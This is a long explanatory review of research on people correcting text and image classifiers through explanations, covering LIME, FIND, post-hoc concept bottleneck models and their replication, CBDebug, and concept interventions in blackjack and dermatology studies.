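Hardly anyone understood that folder size also affects the classifier's predictions, even though the explanation beside each message included a bar chart of folder sizes. The editing group scored 1.8 out of 8 on questions about this and the labelling group 0.6, and most people in both groups got all of them wrong. Folder size had caused much of the confusion in the earlier email study, so users who learned about the words could still have been surprised by how folder size affected predictions.

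People with a better understanding tended to have better classifiers, but the correlation was only 0.28. It was calculated across both groups, and the editing group did better on both measures, so part of the correlation may have nothing to do with understanding.

### Crowd workers who only deleted words

An easier job is to delete words that obviously have nothing to do with the topic. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) gave this job to Amazon Mechanical Turk workers who knew something about religion but were not machine-learning experts. The classifier was a support vector machine that sorted messages from two internet discussion groups, one about Christianity and one about atheism. This form of the model has no readable weight for each word, so the researchers used their own method, LIME, which works with any classifier and estimates how much each word in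 a text contributed to a single prediction.

The classifier had learned to rely on authors' names and other details of the message headers. It sorted 94.0 per cent of the test messages from the same groups correctly, but only 57.3 per cent of a new collection of web pages about the two subjects, where guessing would have scored 50. When the researchers removed many of the misleading features by hand, accuracy fell to 88.6 per cent on the test messages but rose to 69.0 per cent on the web pages. Someone who saw only the scores on the test messages would have rejected the better classifier. Most workers who compared explanations of the two classifiers picked the better one.

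In the deletion experiment, ten workers each saw ten messages, with the ten most influential words in each, and marked words that the classifier should not use. The researchers deleted those words and retrained, which gave ten new classifiers. Five workers then examined each of these, and five more examined each of the resulting 50, giving 250 classifiers after three rounds. Average accuracy on the web pages rose with every round, although the workers did not know about this test. Each round took 3.6 minutes per person, so a chain of three people took just under 11 minutes.

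The workers saw messages picked either at random or by the importance of their words. The second method set a word's importance to the square root of its summed weights across messages, so a word with a weight of 1 in nine messages scored 3. It then repeatedly chose the message that added the most importance from words not yet covered. Workers who saw messages chosen this way deleted 200 words over three rounds, compared with 157 for random selection, and their classifiers did better. This partly solves the problem that had held up the Enron pairs, since the program picks out the words to check. The workers also didn't have to set weights, because retraining recalculated them from the remaining words.

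The workers also largely agreed with each other. Of the 200 words, 174 were chosen by at least half of the workers, and 68 by all of them. This suggests that the misleading words were easy to spot, as one would expect of surnames in a debate about God. The experiment did not include a group that spent the same 11 minutes labelling web pages, so it can't show whether deleting words was the best use of the time.

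A better-known experiment in the same paper involved a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. All 27 participants were graduate students who had taken at least one machine learning course, so the experiment does not provide evidence about lay people.

### Switching off a neural network's hidden features

Deleting words works less well for neural networks, which combine words into unnamed hidden features before classifying a text. In *FIND*, Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020) visualized these features for crowd workers and switched off the ones the workers thought irrelevant.

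They used convolutional networks, which scan a text for short phrases. Each network had 30 hidden features: ten that responded to two-word phrases, ten to three-word phrases and ten to four-word phrases. A final layer gave every feature a weight for each possible answer and added up the results. The procedure had four steps:

1. For each feature, the program collected the phrases in the training texts that activated it and drew them as a word cloud, with stronger phrases in larger type. To find these phrases, it worked backwards from the feature's value and divided that value among the words in proportion to what each had contributed.
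2. Ten workers on Mechanical Turk looked at each cloud and said which answer it suggested, if any.
3. If their combined verdict did not match the way the network used the feature, the program disabled it by multiplying its weights by zero.
4. The program retrained the final layer on the original data so that the remaining weights could adjust. Everything before that layer stayed as it was.

The network's original output is softmax(**Wf** + **b**), where **f** is the list of feature values, **W** holds the weights, **b** holds a constant for each answer, and softmax turns the totals into probabilities. FIND replaces **W** with **W** ⊙ **Q**, where **Q** is a table of ones and zeros of the same size and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. One feature in a network for restaurant reviews had a weight of 0.209 for "positive" and 0.385 for "negative", so the network treated its phrases as a sign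 of a bad review, but some workers read them as praise. If the feature had a value of 2, it would add 0.418 to the positive total and 0.770 to the negative one, and setting the feature's column in **Q** to zeros would remove both.

### Whether people could tell good features from bad

The first experiment tested whether the workers' ratings of the word clouds predicted how useful the features were. The researchers trained networks on very little data, 500 restaurant reviews or 100 product reviews, so that some features would be poor. They ranked the 30 features by the workers' scores and disabled them ten at a time. F1 for the restaurant reviews was 0.732 with all 30 features. It fell to 0.676 without the ten best-rated features and to 0.710 without the middle ten. It rose to 0.743 without the ten worst-rated, but this gain was smaller than the variation between the three training runs.

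For the product reviews, which the network had to sort into four categories, people's ratings again ranked the features in the right order. But disabling even the ten worst-rated features lowered F1 slightly, from 0.829 to 0.821, so a feature that looks useless to people can still carry some information.

The method did not work as well on a bidirectional LSTM, a network that reads a text word by word in both directions. On restaurant reviews, removing the ten best-rated features left F1 almost unchanged (0.798 against 0.799), while removing the middle ten lowered it to 0.785. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues suspected that their word clouds did not accurately show what these features did. If so, the workers may have judged the clouds sensibly without providing useful information about the network.

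### Reducing gender bias

The goal of the second experiment was to reduce gender bias. One network classified short biographies as describing a surgeon or a nurse, and it often mistook female surgeons for nurses and male nurses for surgeons. Another detected abusive messages and tended to flag harmless ones that mentioned women.

To measure bias, the researchers took the difference between the overall error rate and the rate for texts that mention men, did the same for texts that mention women, and added the two differences. For example, if a detector wrongly flags 10 per cent of all harmless messages, 5 per cent of those about men and 20 per cent of those about women, its bias in false alarms is 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15. They calculated the same figure for misses. For the biographies, a false alarm is a surgeon classified as a nurse, and a miss is a nurse classified as a surgeon.

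| Who chose the features | Features disabled (of 30) | Bias in false alarms | Bias in misses | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Surgeon or nurse** | | | | |
| Nobody (original) | 0 | 0.250 | 0.338 | 0.950 |
| Crowd workers | 11.3 | 0.163 | 0.149 | 0.934 |
| One annotator, stricter rule | 12 | 0.118 | 0.085 | 0.933 |
| **Abusive or not** | | | | |
| Nobody (original) | 0 | 0.232 | 0.212 | 0.783 |
| Crowd workers | 12 | 0.303 | 0.220 | 0.770 |
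| One annotator, stricter rule | 18 | 0.205 | 0.184 | 0.743 |

The crowd workers' choices clearly reduced bias in the biography network but lowered F1 slightly. Their choices increased bias in the abuse detector, and did so again when the researchers tested it on a second collection of messages.

The workers were told not to treat gendered words as a sign of either answer, and they did not ignore this. But many features responded to phrases such as "his surgical expertise", which mix gender with what the network is supposed to detect. A worker who says this phrase suggests a surgeon has answered correctly, so the feature stays. The abuse detector had features for phrases that were both abusive and about women, such as "these girls are terrible", and the workers kept those too. Disabling 12 other features may have made the detector depend more on these.

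The annotator in the table used a blunter rule and disabled every feature whose main phrases contained a gendered word, even if they also contained useful words. This reduced both kinds of bias in both networks, although the bias in false alarms hardly changed on the second collection of abusive messages. The abuse detector lost 18 of its 30 features and four points of F1. The annotator could not delete "his" and keep "surgical", as someone editing words can, because the network had already combined them.

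### Preparing a classifier for different texts

The third experiment used the messages about Christianity and atheism again. The researchers disabled about 14 of the 30 features based on the crowd workers' answers. F1 fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on messages from the same discussion groups, but rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on the web pages. Several of the strongest phrases for atheism had been people's names, such as Keith and Schneider, and the score for that class improved by about 15 points. Ribeiro and colleagues found the same trade-off with hand-cleaned data. Judged only by the ordinary test on messages from the same groups, a useful correction would again have looked harmful.

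The gain nearly disappeared in a classifier without such obvious flaws. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues trained a network to tell positive from negative reviews of clothes, then tested it on reviews of music, mixed products and restaurants. They disabled six features based on the workers' answers. One responded to phrases like "my 3 year old", which tend to appear in parents' positive reviews but are irrelevant to an album's quality. F1 on the music reviews rose only from 0.695 to 0.701. Most of the network's features were already relevant, so there was little to correct.

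### How far the method extends

FIND requires people to review every feature. With 30 features and ten workers per question, one small network requires 300 judgments. BERT-base, a 2018 language model that is tiny by current standards, has 768 features before its final layer and would require 7,680. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues suggested switching off larger components of such models instead of single features, but a larger component probably combines even more patterns, which would worsen the problem with "his surgical expertise".

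Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2021), in *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models*, reviewed 15 studies that used feedback on explanations to correct a language-processing model. Almost all involved sorting texts into categories, and only two used pre-trained language models. Five used the same collection of 1990s discussion-group messages that supplied the hockey, baseball and religion texts, partly because it has so many flaws. Four simulated the human feedback and had no participants. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni attribute the focus on sorting partly to convenience, since anyone can say whether a keyword belongs to a topic, while checking a translation or a grammatical analysis takes linguistic training.

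FIND also describes a trade-off between explaining the whole model and explaining single predictions. Its word clouds describe the whole model at once, which worked better for conspicuous faults such as gender bias than for the subtle mismatch between clothes and music reviews. Explanations of single predictions, like those from LIME, can reveal more detail, but someone has to read many of them or rely on the program to pick the right ones.

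More recent tools let people describe the category they want in ordinary language. In the 2024 study *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, 37 non-programmers built personal filters for social media posts by labelling examples, writing rules or instructing a large language model. The instructions produced the best filters, but participants found it hard to improve a filter after the first attempt with any of the methods. When their instructions didn't work well enough, some added labelled examples to the prompt or rewrote it as a list of rules.

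## Removing concepts from an image classifier

An image classifier's features have no names, so someone has to connect them to concepts before anyone can remove a concept. The original concept bottleneck models made this connection during training, which required concept labels that few image collections have. In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) instead added named concepts to networks that were already trained, then asked people to remove the concepts that looked wrong.

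### Adding concepts to a finished network

An image network turns a picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, shortly before it gives an answer. Pictures with similar content tend to have similar embeddings. The post-hoc method keeps the part of the network that produces the embedding and replaces the rest.

To add the concept "stripes", the researchers take 50 pictures with stripes and 50 without, then train a simple classifier to find the direction that best separates the two sets of embeddings. The pictures don't have to come from the network's training data. If no labelled pictures are available, the direction can come from CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on captioned images. CLIP gives words and pictures the same kind of embedding, so the embedding of the word "stripes" can stand for the concept. The researchers find words to try in ConceptNet, a public database of facts such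 as "a cat has whiskers". CLIP is less reliable for specialist terms like "blue-whitish veil", a sign of melanoma.

The score of a concept measures how far the picture's embedding points in the concept's direction:

score = (**f** · **c**) / ‖**c**‖²

Here **f** is the embedding and **c** is the direction. A new final layer gives every concept a weight for each class, and people edit these weights. The layer adds up the weighted concept scores for each class, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest total.

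The conversion reduces accuracy. With 170 everyday concepts, accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, fell from 70.1 to 52.0 per cent. With the 112 bird attributes mentioned earlier, accuracy fell only from 61.2 to 58.8 per cent. A hybrid version adds a second route from the embedding straight to the answer and recovers most of the loss (68.0 per cent on CIFAR-100), but a removed concept can still influence the answer through this route.

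### Setting a weight to zero

Suppose that every table in the training pictures has a dog beside it, and the model has learned these weights for "table": dog 0.5, legs 0.3 and wood 0.2. Removal sets the dog weight to zero. It does so only for "table", so a model that also has to recognise dogs can go on using the concept for that. The remaining weights are then multiplied by

1 + (sum of removed weights / sum of remaining weights)

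which in this case is 1 + 0.5/0.5 = 2. The new weights are legs 0.6 and wood 0.4, and they add up to 1, as the old ones did.

Removing a concept's weight corrects some mistakes only if the remaining weights are then rescaled. Take a picture of a table without a dog, in which legs and wood each score 1 and dog scores 0. The total for "table" is 0.5. If the total for "bed" is 0.7, the model wrongly predicts "bed". Removing the dog weight leaves the total for "table" at 0.5, because the dog score was already 0. Rescaling raises it to 1.0, and the model predicts "table". Removal alone corrects only the opposite mistake, in which a dog on a bed adds 0.5 to the total for "table".

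Yuksekgonul and colleagues measured both effects in ten scenarios where they knew which concept was spurious. They built the scenarios from MetaShift, a collection that groups photographs of an object by what else is in them. In one scenario, the tables in the training pictures all appeared with dogs and those in the test pictures with cats. On average, the unedited models recognised 65.6 per cent of the test pictures of the affected class. Removal raised this to 68.6 per cent, and removal with rescaling raised it to 75.0 per cent. Retraining on pictures from the test setting reached 85.9 per cent, but editing needs no such pictures. The hybrid models gained less from removal and rescaling, from 65.7 to 71.3 per cent, as one would expect if they still used some information about the spurious concept.

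### Thirty practitioners and nine scenarios

In practice nobody tells the user which concept is spurious, so the user study gave 30 volunteers nine new scenarios without naming the fault. For example, all the training pictures of keyboards might include a cat, while the test pictures did not. For each scenario, participants saw the five classes the model had to tell apart, the name of the affected class, and the ten concepts with the highest weights for it. The instructions suggested removing concepts that seemed unrelated to the class. Participants did not learn how accurate any model was until they had finished.

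The study was aimed at machine-learning practitioners and researchers. The paper says such edits require little knowledge of the model's architecture. That may be true, but these participants already knew what it means for a classifier to fail on new data.

They removed 3.65 concepts per scenario on average and took about 34 seconds. The table compares their edits with random removal of the same number of concepts, a "greedy" search that used the test results to pick the concept whose removal helped most at each step, and retraining on pictures from the test setting. The right-hand column averages the results Yuksekgonul and colleagues list for each scenario.

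| Change to the model | Accuracy on the affected class | Accuracy on all five classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 80.3% |
| Random removal | 60.4% | 79.9% |
| Removal by participants | 71.9% | 82.2% |
| Greedy removal | 74.0% | 82.3% |
| Retraining on target data | 82.4% | 79.9% |

Since random removal did slight harm, the gain must have come from the participants' choices. Accuracy on the other classes hardly changed overall, whereas it would have fallen if the model had simply answered "keyboard" more often. With five classes of equal size, a 9.9-point gain in one adds 2.0 points to overall accuracy, and the actual increase was 1.9. Retraining helped the affected class twice as much as the participants did, but it lowered accuracy on the other classes enough that overall accuracy ended slightly below where it started.

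Each of the 30 participants improved the models on average, but only eight did so in every scenario. Gains varied widely between scenarios. Accuracy rose from 52.0 to 78.7 per cent for keyboards, but only from 42.0 to 45.9 per cent for televisions, which had always appeared with a fireplace in training. The greedy search reached only 48.3 per cent on televisions, while retraining reached 88.0 per cent, so the ten concepts shown probably covered little of the fault. For couches, which had always appeared with cats in training, participants reached 75.1 per cent and the greedy search 88.2 per cent, so participants missed better choices on the list.

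### A replication that found no benefit

*[Re] On the Reproducibility of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Midavaine, Cánez Ildefonso and colleagues, 2024) repeated the main experiments. It broadly confirmed that the conversion preserves most of a network's accuracy and can work without labelled concept data, but it did not confirm that editing improves the model.

Some descriptions of the replication leave out the failed claim about editing. In the notes to their code, Yuksekgonul and colleagues recommend the replication as very detailed but do not mention that claim. The replication's abstract says that the original claims "generally hold", but Midavaine and colleagues go on to list editing as the exception.

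Their slides give results for both kinds of test. When they removed a concept they knew to be spurious, accuracy went from 86.37 to 86.39 per cent, or 86.38 with rescaling. In their user study, accuracy fell from 82.2 per cent to 73.3 after participants' removals, 74.1 after random removal and 74.7 after greedy removal.

The published code indicates that the replication was designed to include the intended change of setting in both tests, which argues against one possible explanation, that the test pictures left nothing to correct. fact-40's *PCBM Metashift*, which prepares the pictures for the known-concept test, defines six scenarios with beds and tables, each with one context for training and another for testing. The same six were among the ten in the original study, where average accuracy on them rose from 64.0 to 73.7 per cent after removal and rescaling. For the user study, the code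 dgcnz posted describes a move from pictures with a given context to pictures without it.

The replication's starting accuracy may be so high because the two teams measured accuracy differently. Its 82.2 per cent is close to the 80.3 per cent that the original models scored on all five classes, and the slides don't specify which kind of accuracy they report. But improvements like the original ones would still have raised five-class accuracy by about two points, whereas the replication found no change in one test and a large loss in the other.

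The underlying network may also matter. dgcnz's instructions for rerunning the known-concept test, in *Reproducing Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, use CLIP, whereas the original test used a network trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. If the classifier built on CLIP relied very little on the dog, that would explain why removing it changed almost nothing. The original set-up is hard to match because the paper names one version of the network in the main text and another in the appendix. Midavaine and colleagues list missing details and code among the problems they met.

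None of this accounts for the losses in the user study. Participants' poor choices cannot be the main reason, because the greedy search, meant to pick the best available removals, lost nearly as much. Perhaps the models needed most of the ten concepts they displayed. Or removal without rescaling may have lowered the affected class's total until other classes overtook it, although the original models had lost only 1.6 points under random removal. The replication's user-study data are not public because of European privacy law, so outsiders cannot easily check these explanations. The 2022 study now provides much weaker evidence than it first seemed to that people can improve a classifier by removal alone.

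### From marked concepts to new training data

A later experiment with different pictures also found that removing concepts could make a post-hoc model worse. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025; machine-learning conference ICLR 2026) gives two reasons. The remaining concepts may carry some of the same information as the removed ones, a problem related to leakage. A model that depended on a shortcut may also never have learned to use the better concepts, so it has little else to use once the shortcut is removed.

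Their method, CBDebug, treats removal as the start of the correction and uses people's choices to change the training data. Take a classifier that tells waterbirds from landbirds and relies on the background:

1. A user marks the concepts that should not count, such as "beach" and "lake". The marks apply to the whole task, so CBDebug cannot drop a concept for one class and keep it for another.
2. The model scores every training picture on the marked concepts. These scores stand in for background labels that nobody has written.
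3. The program gives more weight to pictures that go against the shortcut, such as waterbirds on land.
4. It alters some of the pictures that fit the shortcut, but leaves their class labels as they are.
5. It retrains the model on the weighted and altered pictures.

The weights come from a comparison with shuffled data. The program makes a copy of the class labels and concept scores and shuffles the labels, which breaks any link between bird and background. It then trains a small classifier to judge whether a given combination of label and scores comes from the shuffled copy or the original. If η is the estimated probability that it comes from the shuffled copy, the picture's weight is

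u = η / (1 − η)

A combination that is rare in the original data but common after shuffling gets a large weight. The Waterbirds collection, in which researchers deliberately correlated bird type with background, has 4,795 training pictures. Only 56 of its 1,113 waterbirds are on land. If labels were independent of backgrounds, about 825 of the 3,554 land pictures would show waterbirds. With perfect background labels and a perfect classifier, each of the 56 pictures would therefore get a weight of 825/56, or 14.7.

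The weights that CBDebug calculated from one participant's marks were less extreme, averaging 7.1 for waterbirds on land and 0.6 for waterbirds on water. They still raised land pictures' share of the total weight from 5 to about 39 per cent among waterbirds, and lowered it from 95 to about 88 per cent among landbirds. The background remained predictive of the type of bird, but much less so.

Very large weights on a few pictures can make training unstable, which is the reason for altering pictures as well. The chance that CBDebug alters a picture is

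((largest weight − u) / (largest weight − smallest weight))²

If the weights run from 0.5 to 8.5, a picture with the smallest weight is certain to be altered, while one with a weight of 4.5 has a 25 per cent chance. For models with text concepts, the program blends the picture with a computer-generated image of a marked concept, using three parts picture to one part generated image. A picture of a waterbird on a lake might gain a faint overlay of bamboo. Because the picture is still labelled "waterbird", the model learns that bamboo does not make something a landbird.

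### Six students mark the concepts

Six computer science graduate students volunteered to mark concepts. The paper describes its method as a tool for domain experts, but the study did not recruit anyone for their knowledge of birds. The instructions also gave the students a good idea of what to look for, by explaining how a wolf classifier can come to rely on snow and by saying that the list of text concepts included some potentially misleading ones.

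Each student worked with a post-hoc model that used text concepts and with PIP-Net, which uses recurring patches of the training images as its concepts. For PIP-Net, the students saw sets of similar patches without names. Both models classified the Waterbirds pictures and MetaShift pictures of cats and dogs in which the animal was linked to an indoor or outdoor setting. The table gives worst-group accuracy, averaged over the six students' sessions for every row except the unedited models.

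| Method | Patches, birds | Patches, cats and dogs | Text, birds | Text, cats and dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 71.9% | 52.4% | 25.8% | 84.5% |
| Removal only | 74.4% | 55.0% | 13.9% | 73.9% |
| Removal and ordinary retraining | 72.5% | 53.3% | 33.2% | 84.4% |
| ProtoPDebug | 71.6% | 52.4% | not applicable | not applicable |
| Reweighting only | 74.2% | 56.1% | 55.6% | 87.3% |
| CBDebug | 79.4% | 57.3% | 51.9% | 89.3% |

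Removal alone helped the patch models a little and hurt the text models badly. Enouen and Galhotra suggest this is because the text models used only about 10 to 30 concepts, compared with 100 to 200 patches in PIP-Net, so each removal took away more of the information the model relied on. They also describe removal as setting weights to zero and do not mention rescaling, which produced most of the improvement in the 2022 experiments with known concepts, so their test is somewhat less favorable to removal than it might have been.

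The students' marks were far more useful for guiding retraining. On the bird pictures, the text model's worst-group accuracy doubled from 25.8 to 51.9 per cent. Guessing between two classes would score about the same, though, and the standard deviation across sessions was 16.2 points. Reweighting without altered pictures scored 55.6 per cent, with a similar spread, so it's not clear that the alterations helped this model. The alterations helped PIP-Net more on the same pictures.

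The data had to change because ordinary retraining let the text model replace removed concepts with related ones. The model's strongest evidence for a waterbird had included "beach", "harbor" and "lake". When the researchers removed such concepts and retrained on the same pictures, "water" took their place. For landbirds, "bamboo" appeared after "forest" and "tree" were removed. After CBDebug, the five strongest concepts for each class all described birds, though some were odd. "Orange nape" is not an obvious sign of a waterbird, and the equivalent list for cats included "bird".

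ProtoPDebug, an earlier method by Bontempelli and colleagues, also retrains the model after people have marked bad concepts, but it leaves the training pictures unchanged. It collects the image patches that people want the model to stop using and adds a penalty during retraining whenever the model responds to them. The method did not improve worst-group accuracy here, and it does not apply to the text models, because retraining them changes only the final weights and not the part that detects concepts. These results come from the developers of a competing method, however, and cover only two collections of pictures.

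### Agreement about patches and words

Two students marked each trained model so that Enouen and Galhotra could check how much the students agreed. For image patches, average agreement was 97.9 per cent on the birds and 82.4 per cent on the cats and dogs. For text concepts, it was only 51.4 and 44.8 per cent, respectively.

The patch and word tasks required different judgments. The instructions for patches were to mark those that did not focus on the right object, and anyone can see whether a patch shows feathers or bamboo. For words, students had to mark concepts that seemed irrelevant to the prediction or did not cause it. Judging whether "olive crown" is a good reason to call something a landbird requires an ornithologist's knowledge. Words can also be ambiguous. One of the cat model's strongest concepts was "mouse", which could mean a computer mouse on a desk or a cat's prey.

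The paper does not define its measure of agreement. If it is the share of concepts on which two students made the same decision, 51 per cent is about what coin tosses would give. If it is only the overlap between the concepts they marked, the figure is less worrying.

Retraining with the students' marks usually improved the text models, possibly because different marks can carry the same information. For example, a student who marks "beach" and another who marks "lake" both pick out pictures with water, and CBDebug would give those pictures similar weights. The 2022 study tested randomly chosen marks, but Enouen and Galhotra did not, so their results can't show how much the students' judgment contributed.

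### A language model in place of the students

For the text concepts, Enouen and Galhotra also replaced the students with GPT-3.5-turbo, which was already outdated in 2025. Their prompt described the classification task and defined a spurious concept as one that is not a physical attribute of the object but may occur with the label because of biased data. The language model then judged every concept on the list.

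GPT-3.5-turbo's feedback worked about as well as the students'. Worst-group accuracy after CBDebug was 58.3 per cent on the birds, against 51.9 with the students' feedback, and 87.5 per cent on the cats and dogs, against 89.3. Neither difference means much given the spread of the results. GPT-3.5-turbo marked more concepts on average than the students did. When the researchers removed these without retraining, worst-group accuracy on the birds dropped to 2.5 per cent, so CBDebug relied on retraining to recover the lost accuracy.

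Some of the improvement is possible without feedback on concepts. The paper reports results for Learning from Failure, a 2020 method that trains a deliberately biased model and gives more weight to the pictures that model gets wrong. With PIP-Net, this method raised worst-group accuracy on the birds from 71.9 to 75.4 per cent, about half of CBDebug's gain. On the cats and dogs, it reached 56.0 per cent, compared with 57.3 per cent for CBDebug with the students' marks.

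These results leave less for a person to do than the 2022 study suggested. In the automated version, people still supplied the rule that only the animal itself should count. Applying that rule to "beach" and "hooked beak" took common knowledge, which a language model also has. A person's marks should be more useful when they depend on information the language model was not given. Enouen and Galhotra point out that an expert may want to keep a "spurious" concept that will remain predictive in practice. For example, a nature reserve that photographs birds only in their usual habitats might want the background to count.

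Medical images are a harder test of the automated feedback. On a collection of skin lesion images, where the misleading features included rulers, ink marks and hair, Enouen and Galhotra measured how often the model ranked a malignant lesion above a benign one. CBDebug with GPT-3.5-turbo's feedback raised this from 39.3 to 58.0 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They did not compare this with feedback from dermatologists, who would know why the rulers and ink marks were in the pictures.

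Someone who knows what the classifier is for may also have to decide whether a correction is an improvement, because a list of concepts can't settle that. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the classifier had to tell blonde hair from dark and had relied on whether the face was male or female. CBDebug with automated feedback raised worst-group accuracy from 8.7 to 51.3 per cent but lowered average accuracy from 76.2 to 68.7 per cent.

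## Correcting a model's concepts one case at a time

Removing the concept "beach" from a bird classifier affects every photograph it sorts, so someone has to decide whether the classifier should use that concept in general. An intervention corrects a concept's score for one photograph, so the person only has to look at that photograph.

Take a thrush photographed in deep shade. Suppose the model scores "wing colour: black" at 0.9, "wing colour: brown" at 0.1 and "speckled breast" at 0.4, and chooses between two birds by comparing these totals:

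blackbird = 2 × black wing

thrush = 2 × brown wing + speckled breast

Blackbird gets 1.8 and thrush 0.6, so the model chooses the wrong label. Someone who can see that the wing is not black sets the black-wing score to 0. Blackbird's total drops to 0, thrush keeps its 0.6, and the label changes to thrush. If she had raised the breast score to 1 instead, thrush would have reached only 1.2 and the label would not have changed.

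Someone correcting a bird classifier's prediction of wing colour doesn't need to know what a thrush is. Koh and colleagues proposed interventions partly for settings like this, in which people can identify a wing colour more easily than a species. This makes interventions attractive for people who know neither machine learning nor the task, but the original experiments included neither such people nor experts.

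### An oracle in place of a person

In 2020, Koh and colleagues made the corrections with a program they called an oracle, which replaced the model's score for a concept with the concept's true value from the labelled data. On the knee x-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts cut the typical error from more than 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. On the birds, the error fell substantially only after the oracle corrected several groups of concepts, partly because it chose the groups at random.

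The bird oracle had an advantage over any birdwatcher because its answers came from species-level labels. The original concept labels were noisy, so the researchers gave every bird the attributes that most of its species had. If more than half of the crows were labelled as having black wings, all crows were given that label. The "true" wing colour therefore described the species, which is what the model was trying to predict. The oracle also never misread a photograph, and it corrected all the wing colours at once, so that raising "brown" also lowered "black". Koh and colleagues called the bird results optimistic because of the species-level labels and because real experts make mistakes. They thought a radiologist and a model might do better together than either alone, but said more careful human studies were needed to show it.

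Replacing a model's concept scores with the true values doesn't always help. The effect depends on how the model was trained, which a user can't see. In one control model for the x-rays, the researchers gave the arthritis grade far more weight in training than the concepts, and correcting its concept scores made its grades slightly worse. Models whose second stage had learned from true concept values gained the most when the oracle corrected all ten concepts, but did slightly worse than the others when it corrected none.

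### Which concept to correct first

People will not check 112 attributes of a bird, so the order matters. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared several ways of choosing. One picks the concepts about which the model is least certain, ranking each by

1 / |score − 0.5|

A concept with a score of 0.52 gets an uncertainty of 50 and one with a score of 0.9 gets 2.5, so the first comes up for correction long before the second. On the bird photographs, halving the error took 12 corrections in order of uncertainty, compared with 43 in random order.

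The gap was much smaller when each correction covered a whole group, such as all the concepts for wing colour. Choosing at random then took 11 of the 28 groups, and choosing by uncertainty took 7. This is probably the fairer comparison, because a person who looks at a wing sees its colour and does not answer a separate question about each possible colour.

On a collection of skin images, a different rule worked best. It estimated how much the prediction would change if a concept turned out to be present or absent, and started with the concepts that could change it most. It beat random order by less than the best rules did on the birds.

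All these corrections again came from the true labels. A real person may also be unable to make out the concepts the model is unsure about, such as a beak hidden behind a leaf. In that case, the shorter list would contain the harder questions.

Many studies still simulate the person who corrects the model. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests "human intervention" by having a program add the leading concept of the correct class to a description of the image. Accuracy on the most confusing classes rose by 12 to 14 points, but choosing that concept requires knowing the correct class. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) simulates a person who makes corrections only when the model has misclassified an image, so no correction can spoil a right answer. Such tests are a reasonable check that a model responds to its concepts. According to *Measuring What Matters* (2026), however, the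 value of interventions depends on which concepts and cases people attend to, and a simulation has to rely on assumptions about which those are.

### Blackjack with an adviser

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, presented in July 2025, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues replaced the oracle with people. Their larger study had 104 participants, mostly university staff and students, who ranged from novices to skilled blackjack players. Each played 15 games, the first without advice.

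A blackjack player tries to get close to 21 without going over, and on each turn can take a card, stop, or give up for a smaller loss. The adviser was a concept bottleneck model that scored concepts from a picture of the cards, such as the total of the player's hand and the dealer's first card, then suggested a move. Winning depends partly on luck, so the researchers measured how often players chose the move that a published strategy guide recommends.

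Some participants had an adviser that was right on 98.9 per cent of test hands. Others had one that was right on 81.3 per cent, because it had learned from packs in which the aces and sevens looked different. For each adviser, one group saw only the suggested move and another also saw the concept scores. A third group could change the scores with sliders and watch the suggestion update. A fourth group had sliders and saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the picture behind a score.

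| What participants had | Accurate adviser | Inaccurate adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested move only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Move and concept scores | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| Sliders, not used | 86.6% | 75.7% |
| Sliders, used | 83.8% | 84.3% |
| Sliders and maps, sliders not used | 83.4% | 83.5% |
| Sliders and maps, sliders used | 83.4% | 86.6% |

Only 23 of the 52 people who had sliders used them. They made 243 changes, about two thirds of them to the inaccurate adviser's scores.

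Seeing the concept scores improved players' accuracy (p = 0.042), but this was a one-tailed test, which tests only for improvement. A two-tailed test, which also allows for harm, would give about 0.08, so the evidence is only suggestive. Players who changed scores did not do significantly better than those without sliders (p = 0.27) or those who left their sliders alone (p = 0.195). The paper's text and summary figures are inconsistent about which players did better overall, but the results for separate groups show gains only with the inaccurate adviser.

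These comparisons are also weak because people chose whether to use the sliders, and those who did may have been more careful players to begin with. It is safer to compare everyone who had sliders with everyone who could see the scores but not change them. With the accurate adviser, people who could only see the scores got 91.0 per cent, and all the slider groups did worse. With the inaccurate adviser, people who could only see the scores got 81.4 per cent, and three of the four slider groups did better, by 2 to 5 points. Neither pattern is firm, because each group had only about six slider users on average.

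Changing scores had a clearer effect on agreement with the adviser. Players followed a suggestion on 86.7 per cent of the 60 moves for which they changed at least one score, compared with 77.1 per cent of other moves (p = 0.041). But this counts a match with any suggestion the adviser had shown, and a player who moves the sliders may see several. Players matched its last suggestion on 83.3 per cent of the 60 moves, only about four moves more than the rate on other moves would give.

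Furby and colleagues interpreted the rise in agreement as a rise in trust, though accuracy did not rise significantly. On the same 60 moves, players had matched the adviser's first suggestion 76.7 per cent of the time, about as often as everyone else, so some of the later agreement may have come from players who adjusted the scores until the adviser suggested the move they already had in mind.

### Clinicians and skin images

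The second study involved 12 doctors, both consultants and trainees, who had expertise in dermatology but varied in their experience with computers. Each classified ten photographs as melanoma, a dangerous cancer, or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model scored 22 clinical concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale". It correctly classified 88.5 per cent of its ordinary test images but only seven of these ten.

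All 12 clinicians could change the scores, and half also had saliency maps. Seven of the 12 made 93 changes, which affected 32 of the 120 judgements. Two clinicians made nearly 60 of those changes, so the results reflect those two as much as clinicians in general. The clinicians with maps made only 11 changes, perhaps because they had already found answers to some of their questions in the maps.

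Clinicians who intervened were right 78.6 per cent of the time and those who didn't were right 78.0 per cent of the time, a difference too small to be meaningful in a group this size. Nobody worked without the tool, so the study can't show whether the model helped them.

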